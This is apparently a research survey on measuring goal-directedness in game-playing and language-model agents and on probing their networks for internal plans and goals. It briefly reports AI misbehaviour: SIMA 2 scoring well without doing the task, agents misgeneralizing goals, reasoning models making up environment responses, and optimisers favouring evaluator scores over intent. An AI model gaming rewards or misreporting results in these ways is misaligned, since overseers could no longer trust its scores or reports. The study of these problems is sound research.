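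*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds that is built on the language model Gemini and takes instructions from a person in ordinary language. The agent can also practise in a new game on tasks that Gemini sets and scores. Unlike AlphaStar, which played one game for one fixed reward, SIMA 2 can pursue different aims in the same world. However, its practice scores depend on Gemini's judgement, so it can more easily earn a high score without doing the task than it could under the rules of StarCraft.

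### Proof checkers in place of game rules

Mathematical proofs can be checked as strictly as moves in a game. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system built using Lean that treats proving a theorem much as AlphaZero treats a game.

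The state is the set of available assumptions and remaining goals that Lean displays at a given point in a proof. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A tree search tries the promising ones, Lean computes the result of each, and the run ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out. Lean can also restore any earlier state, so the search can abandon a failed attempt without penalty.

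AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest part counts towards the return, so AlphaProof learns to divide problems evenly. For example, a split into parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics has a return of −8, including the split itself, while a split into 5 and 5 has a return of −6, although both proofs contain 11 tactics.

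AlphaProof lacks some of the conditions that AlphaZero had. A tactic can be almost any text, so the search samples from the network's suggestions instead of listing every legal move. Mathematics also has no opening position from which self-play could reach every problem, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof practised proving or disproving. Even mistranslated problems were useful practice, since they were still valid statements. Before this, the network had learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and from human proofs, so it needed imitation to get started, as AlphaStar did.

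For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train at run time. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns from its attempts to solve them. The table gives the share of problems it solved with different amounts of computation, measured in time on one of Google's AI chips.

| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems (university level) |
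|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved about another tenth of the problems when it searched 360 times longer. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after two to three days of extra training on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score reached silver-medal level. Language models have since solved open research problems. A language-model agent can also use Lean as a tool. The model then decides when to check a step and does not need tree search.

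Training gave AlphaProof the general aim of finding short proofs, and the user supplies the theorem. Replacing a theorem with its negation redirects AlphaProof immediately, because its network receives the goal as part of its input, through Lean's display of what remains to be proved. The network has learned to estimate values for many goals, whereas AlphaZero's network has learned values for only one.

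*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a system in which the user usually defines success. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. Language models then modify some of the best programs found so far, and the evaluator scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to encryption code, only correct programs that rank near the top join the pool of programs to build on, and the selection keeps that pool varied so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

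AlphaEvolve, like RAP, runs its search outside the language model, but it selects whole programs instead of individual steps. The model writes programs from a task description, and the evaluator's scores determine which ones stay in the pool. If the description and the evaluator conflict, the pool will fill with programs that score well, even if they don't fit the description.

With an exact checker, the difficulty therefore moves to stating the goal. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. At the Olympiad, human experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what they asked for. AlphaZero's designers did not need to do this work because the rules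 of chess define a win.

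## Formal measures of goal-directedness

When a goal is defined exactly, as winning is in chess, researchers can calculate how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing that goal. They have proposed several ways to do this, which measure different things, so an agent can score high on one and low on another.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it is pursuing some goal, though perhaps not very well, than by assuming that it chooses at random.

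The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. To get predictions from it, we have to say how a fallible agent with that goal would behave. MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that an agent could achieve, from the worst to the best, and for each one take the most random policy that achieves it. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) A less random policy would add assumptions that have nothing to do with the goal. In a Markov decision process, these policies all have the form

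p(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Q(s, a) is roughly the utility to expect after taking action a in state s, and for a single decision it is exactly that. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, at high values it nearly always takes the best action, and at negative values it favours bad ones.

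If the agent has n options at some decision, random choice gives each a probability of 1/n. The score adds up the advantage of the goal-based prediction over all the decisions, using whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

E means the average over what the agent actually does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and moves one way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The formula predicts exactly this when β is log 2, and the score is

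0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any agent that cannot affect the outcome. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance, but they leave this change out for simplicity.

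The sign of β can matter in chess. In the position discussed earlier, taking a pawn wins 40% of the time, defending 55% and sacrificing a knight 80%. A reinforcement learner that always sacrifices the knight scores log 3, or 1.10 nats, for the goal of winning. The imitation learner, which copies people and plays the three moves 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, scores 0.28 for the same goal. But its best-fitting β is about −5.6, so its moves look like a weak attempt to lose. It also scores 0.28 for the goal of taking the pawn, so we can't tell from this position alone whether it wants to lose or wants the pawn.

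### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but most of the top row is a cliff, and a wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square towards it. The goal square is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

They calculated one score for this reward and another for an unknown goal. To estimate the second score, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes took random actions.

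| Share of random actions | Score for the actual reward | Score for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random. A perfect policy scores 37.8 for the actual reward, but the score is already very low at 10% randomness. This is probably because the formula assumes that serious mistakes are rare, while these agents stepped off the cliff as readily as they made harmless errors. A language-model agent that sometimes breaks the format a chess program requires could get a lower score for the same reason, since such errors need not become rarer when their consequences are worse.

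The other experiment used perfect policies but enlarged the goal, which made it easier to reach.

| Number of goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to succeed, because more policies succeed by accident. As the task became easier, the score for the actual reward fell, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the perfect policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the actual reward did. With one goal square, the score was lower for an unknown goal than for the actual reward. This shows that the network's search can miss the best utility function, so its scores are lower bounds.

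### MEG in a game of chess

The highest possible score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. For a chess player who makes 40 moves with 30 options each, this is 40 × log 30, or about 136 nats. For 20 moves with 30 options each, it is about 68 nats.

Length alone can therefore produce a high score. Suppose the formula typically gives a player's moves a probability of 40%. The player scores log(0.4 × 30), or about 2.5 nats, per move. That adds up to 199 nats in an 80-move game, which is more than a perfect player could score in 40 moves. Dividing by the number of moves solves this problem, but agents with different sets of actions remain hard to compare. A command line accepts about 10¹⁹⁸ strings of 100 characters, so an agent could score up to 456 nats with a single command, much of it just for not typing random characters.

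Even a perfect chess player would usually score well below the maximum. If 10 of 30 moves are equally good, the formula divides the predicted probability equally among them, and the move scores log 30 − log 10 = 1.1 nats instead of 3.4. AlphaZero gets no extra reward for winning quickly, so such ties would often occur in positions that are already won.

An exact calculation would require a Q value for every move in every position that a fallible player might reach. This is feasible for a grid of 40 squares but not for chess, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method may be intractable for large problems. A strong engine's estimates of the chance of winning could replace the exact values, but the score would then partly measure agreement with the engine. The method also needs access to the environment to work out what other policies would have achieved. A chess program provides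 this access, but nobody can rerun the environment of an agent that sends emails to real people.

A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues could make long games easier to study. If an agent's early decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For AlphaZero, the position after move 20, with details such as castling rights and recent moves, contains everything from its earlier play that can affect the result, so an investigator could look for evidence in the first 20 moves. A language-model agent's later moves also depend on the plans and notes in its context, so the intermediate state would have to include those as well.

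### Measuring an agent that takes instructions

A utility function used to measure a language-model agent's goal-directedness must depend on the instruction the agent is given. Suppose a mouse trained to obey is told "get the cheese" half the time and "avoid the cheese" the other half, and always complies. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, its goal-directedness score is 0, because it gets the cheese as often as a random mouse would. If the function gives 1 for doing as instructed and −1 otherwise, the score is 0.69.

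The choice of outcome can also make the score meaningless. If an agent always takes the same action in the same situation, some utility function gives 1 to exactly those actions and 0 to everything else, so the agent gets the maximum score for that function whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The target should be something the text brings about, such as the result of the game.

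A high score also applies only to the situations in which someone observed the agent, so it cannot rule out goal misgeneralization.

### Adjusting for capability

MEG tends to increase with skill, because stronger players find good moves more often. Everitt and colleagues think that performance says more about an agent's capability than about its goal-directedness. They therefore compare the agent with what it could have achieved:

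goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random).

Each term is an average return. "Random" is the return from choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is the return the agent would get if it fully used its capabilities.

For example, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, the agent is capable of 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. A less capable agent that built a 17 cm tower, the tallest it could manage, would score 1.

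Everitt and colleagues estimate what is achievable by testing the parts of a task separately. To build the tower, a model has to identify the tallest blocks with a measuring tool that has a typical error of 10%. One reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of four readings by about 0.5 cm. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower in which the model made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

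The researchers also had models divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another version, the models had to build the towers too. One action in five went wrong at random, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The final task combined measuring, planning and building. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three to five blocks.

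No model made full use of its abilities in the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models often took too few measurements when building a tower. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block in these tests was taller than 10 cm. Longer contexts did not explain the shortfall.

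Low goal-directedness did not always go with low capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, yet did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. The models' ranking was broadly similar in all four tasks. This ranking also matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models.

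Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when its system prompt told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when the prompt said that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouraging prompt, it fell far short of what it could have achieved.

Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason, but left them out of these early-2025 results because those models often made up the environment's responses. Newer agents rely heavily on reasoning, so their scores could be very different.

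The method assumes that models do their best on the separate parts. If a model is careless there too, the estimate of what it can achieve will be too low and its score too high. For example, if the separate tests implied that the agent above could achieve only 16.5 cm, its 17 cm tower would score 1.33, which would show that the tests had underestimated it. The score also measures only how well the model pursues the instructed goal. A model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead.

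### What AlphaZero could have achieved

For AlphaZero, "achievable" could mean the best result from the same network with the same amount of search. AlphaZero would then score 1, because it always runs the search it is given and plays the most visited move, which makes its actual and achievable results equal.

Someone might instead treat the policy network alone as an AlphaZero that isn't using its search. Ruoss and colleagues rated AlphaZero at 1777 without search and 2470 with it. Taking these ratings literally, and assuming that a random player scores about zero, the result depends heavily on the opponent:

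| Opponent's rating | Policy alone | With search | Goal-directedness of the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2470 | 2% | 50% | 0.04 |
| 1000 | 98.9% | 99.98% | 0.99 |

Neither figure measures effort. The network cannot start a search, so its results without one reflect someone's decision to switch the search off.

A fairer test would follow Everitt and colleagues in comparing the same skill in isolation and as part of a larger task. An investigator could collect positions in which an agent had a forced mate during its games, then give them back to the agent as puzzles. Suppose a language-model agent finds the right move in 50% of these positions during games and in 80% of the puzzles, and that random choice would find it 3% of the time. Its score is (50 − 3) / (80 − 3) = 0.61.

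AlphaZero would score about 1 on this test because it receives puzzles and game positions in the same form, so it has no information that could make it treat either as less important. A language model has the game's whole history in its context and may respond to the same position differently. The test can therefore detect a failing that language-model agents often have and that AlphaZero's design rules out.

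### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask how probable it is that a system is an agent at all. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues, allowing for some errors. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent) = P(behaviour | agent) / ( P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ).

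They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent headed for one balloon. Each possible device chose a direction based on what was in front of it and its last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
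| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1 when it goes straight to a balloon, but 98,000 to 1 when it takes the long detour. Reaching the distant balloon is strong evidence of agency, even by a poor route, because that balloon is hard to reach. When the triangle sets off for one balloon and then goes to another, the agent explanation is better than the device explanation only if the calculation allows for occasional changes of goal. An agent that drifts from its instructions could similarly look like a device to an observer who assumes that goals never change.

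Orseau and colleagues say that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge. Their example is the network that AlphaGo used to suggest moves. It can play well without any search, so one could describe it as a device, but that description would be mostly a long list of weights and much longer than "It wants to win."

Comparing a game agent with a language-model agent would require using the same list of possible goals and the same list of possible devices for both. For language models, it matters greatly whether the list of devices includes imitators. The hypothesis that a model plays whatever people usually play may predict its chess moves better than the hypothesis that it wants to win. If the list contained only simple rules, the hypothesis that the model wants to win could fit best merely because the main alternative was left out.

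### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, however well it blocks the flow, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

In their version, the mouse stands on ice. It ends up where it intended to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with 90% probability. If the mouse goes right, it therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If it learns that the cheese is now usually on the left, or that the ice now usually sends it the wrong way, it should start going left. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position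 only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these can identify every agent in a system and what it values, under strong assumptions. The investigator must be able to change how each part of the system works, and the agents must know about the changes and respond optimally. The result also depends on what counts as the system. A thermostat does not adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but the thermostat together with its designers does. Similarly, the reinforcement learning process is an agent by this definition, while the trained policy usually isn't, because its weights no longer change.

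The number of agents identified can also depend on how detailed the diagram of a system is. Kenton and colleagues analysed an actor-critic system, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Their method finds two agents, one that aims for high predictions from the critic and one that aims to make accurate predictions. A coarser diagram shows a single agent that pursues reward. AlphaZero's training is similar, because only the process as a whole pursues winning.

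If the rules of chess changed so that delivering checkmate lost the game, a language-model agent could adapt as soon as its prompt mentioned the change, whereas AlphaZero would need retraining to adapt fully. To compare the two kinds of agent, an investigator would have to make the same rule changes for both, provide each with information about the changes in a form it can use, and decide beforehand whether retraining counts as adapting. The definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, but the investigator could count how many changes each agent adapts to.

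MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing determines which variables describe how a system works and which describe what happens in it, so the same mouse can contain an agent under one labelling and none under another. They concede that testing a system under changed conditions may separate its real goals from ones that merely fit its usual behaviour.

### A classifier for goal-directed policies

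Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a definition that is easier to compute. Their score is how much more likely a policy is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy gives a 90% probability that a policy came from optimisation, the score is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A stricter version compares policies optimised for rewards that occur in only a few states with policies optimised for rewards spread over many, since an agent has to look further ahead to earn rare rewards.

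In small artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay in the same state. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on either every word of a solution or a single random word, to imitate frequent and rare rewards. A classifier could tell the two kinds of model apart from their internal activity, even when they had learned from a different set of mathematics problems. But learning from a single word of each solution is only loosely similar to pursuing a distant goal, so this is weak evidence that the classifier detected goal-directedness.

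The study covers both reinforcement learning and language models, but it used a separately trained classifier for each, so the scores are not comparable. A common scale would need one classifier trained on both kinds of agent, using features that both have, such as moves in the same game rather than the internal activity of their different networks.

### The objection that goals depend on the observer

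All these measures require someone to choose the possible goals and a model of the agent's situation, so Rajcic and Søgaard do not regard the results as objective. They also point out that the usual models treat everything except the agent as a passive environment. If two mice want the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, including whether the other is bluffing. Game theory can represent this, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

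When a chess agent plays a fixed program, the opponent's replies can count as part of the environment, which largely avoids the problem of other agents. This simplification does not work for Cicero's negotiations in Diplomacy, because the other players form beliefs about Cicero and change their plans. The same is true of a language-model agent that bargains with people.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse a score of 0 in Rajcic and Søgaard's maze without cheese, so it doesn't count random wandering as pursuit. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a score of 0 does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is true, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal does not rule it out.

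Goals that fit an agent's usual behaviour equally well, such as "win" and "win within forty moves", are harder to tell apart. An investigator can give the agent a position in which a quick attack is risky and a slow plan is safe, and see which it chooses. Each such experiment rules out some goals, though finer distinctions will always remain untested. These distinctions can matter, as in CliffWorld, where a goal narrower than the real one best explained the agent's behaviour.

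Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. Many different sets of weights can perform the same task. This experiment doesn't directly contradict Xu and Rivera's, because their classifier used the activity of a running network instead of its weights.

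A measure that depends on a model can still be useful. A chess rating depends on the pool of opponents and on a chosen formula, yet it predicts results well. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations. But a simulation also has to resemble the situations that matter, and they acknowledge that the ways people use agents keep changing.

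Arghal and colleagues reply differently, by checking how much a result depends on irrelevant features. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids and compared each move with the best one. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance, as we would expect if its moves depended on the task and not on accidental features of the layout. However, its accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. They also compared its moves with its apparent beliefs about the grid, decoded from the network, since an agent with mistaken beliefs can make a wrong move while pursuing the right goal.

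### Both kinds on one scale

No published study appears to have used any of these measures to score both a game agent and a language-model agent. Arghal and colleagues tested only a language model, although one could easily train a game agent on the same grids. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a grid, and Everitt and colleagues tested only language models.

The two agents could be compared in a small game such as 4×4 Hex, where a computer can work out the value of every move exactly. This removes the main obstacle to calculating MEG. If both agents chose from the same list of legal moves against the same opponent, their scores per move would be comparable. Showing each agent the same positions inside and outside a game would also provide Everitt and colleagues' measure.

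The investigator would still have to decide how each agent turns its preferences into moves. If a network gives the better of two moves a probability of 80%, a program that picks moves in proportion to these probabilities scores 0.19 nats, as the first mouse did, while one that always picks the more probable move scores 0.69. AlphaZero normally plays its most visited move after training, while language models often choose their words partly at random. A difference in scores could therefore come only from how the agents select moves, and a fair comparison would have to report both agents' results under both methods.

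## Evidence of goals and plans inside the networks

Measures based on behaviour can mislead. An agent may move away from its goal because its map of the environment is wrong. It may also move straight towards the intended goal while pursuing something else in the same direction, as the CoinRun agent did. Researchers have therefore looked for goals and plans inside the networks.

### Probing and intervention

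As a network processes an input, each layer computes a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from these activations, such as where a chess player will move two turns later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though counting in twos requires no planning. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw input for comparison.

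In an intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two similar inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations. Any large edit may disrupt a network, so a good experiment also includes edits that should have no particular effect.

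### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without its search program. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so if it looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

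For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the destination square of the player's second move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle would, on average, lower a probability of 50% only to 37%.

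They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the second move's destination to the first's. Setting one number in that part to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the second move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

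Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seems to consider several lines, but that its look-ahead behavior varies greatly between positions.

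Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* worked out which move each layer would choose and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output did not. In these puzzles, a probe still identified the later winning move with up to 79% accuracy. The last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and steering against this preference recovered the solution in 71.7% of cases.

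This preference for safety seems to be a learned habit that works in ordinary positions and fails in these puzzles, and is probably not a rival goal. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The training search would also have given the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets, and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has neither a search program nor a built-in environment model. The researchers guessed that it might plan by representing, for each square, the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, or that it would never do so. They also looked for a similar representation of the agent's own movements.

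Simple probes could decode both from the activations, much more accurately than from the board alone. The decoded directions formed connected routes between boxes and targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the agent replaced it with a longer one. The decoded plans also became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

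The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. During play, they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for a direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are the results when random patterns were added instead.

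| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Agent pushes a box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level, so these edits changed its route without changing its goal.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to a learned, partial model of the environment. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a planned route and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. The network does not seem to copy a standard search algorithm. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that the network's thinking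 time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, one such algorithm, had to examine.

### Moving a maze agent's target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time.

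The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. Where the paths divided, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

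Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

The channels that Mini and colleagues call representations of a goal may only represent where the cheese is, in which case the edit misleads the agent about the cheese's location without giving it a new aim. The researchers' results partly support this reading, because subtracting the pattern associated with the cheese often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese.

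### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grids. The model received each grid as text, with one token per cell. All of its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in mazes with no loops.

The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the key was useless, 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In another test, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than when the key was absent (71.4% against 75.5%). Since the routes were the same length, this suggests that the model was drawn to the key and had not merely misjudged the distance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

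To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls.

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves were right on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. On the largest grids, about 21 moves in 100 were wrong, and 13 of those 21 would have been right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

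This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Errors in the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the model, and any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to how they chose a single position each for the agent and the goal when the probe's output was blurred.

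After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the map decoded from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, but another probe, which predicted the next ten moves all at once, became better at predicting the first move (from 41.5% to 66.5%). This probe predicted sequences of five or more moves better from activations recorded before the reasoning. It got all five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because an agent often moves several squares in a straight line. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the grid to the choice of the next move.

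These findings about maps and plans rest on probes. Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from a grid with the agent or goal in a different place. Patching a single layer where the probes had decoded the map did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching every layer at the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so that result is weak evidence about the decoded map.

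### Planning the next words

Other researchers have intervened more successfully on simpler kinds of planning in language models. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". In the Qwen-3 models, they found activations that represented the word "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching these activations off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made the models much more accurate on examples where they had wrongly written "a".

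Longer plans are harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed a rhyming couplet about a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In the larger Qwen-3 models, steering towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had.

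*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes alone can make different models appear to use the same kind of plan. In the largest models from three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. These two models relied on the first line's last word throughout.

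Two other studies used tasks closer to those agents perform. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replaced an agent's plan with another in household tasks described in text and measured how much this changed its activations. The change was about a quarter as large at the second action as at the first. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) steered models' representations of an opponent's strategy in simple repeated games. In about 70% of trials, the models' choices moved closer to those they would have made against an opponent using the strategy they had been steered to represent. The researchers conclude that these internal beliefs affect the models' actions, but only weakly.

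### Comparing the evidence

| System | Evidence for a represented goal | Evidence for a represented plan |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's chess network | Not tested | Probes and interventions |
| Sokoban agents | Not tested separately | Probes and interventions |
| Maze agent | Interventions, on the cheese's location | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B in grids | Probes only, for the goal's location | Probes only |
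| Qwen-3 models choosing "a" or "an" | Not tested | Interventions |
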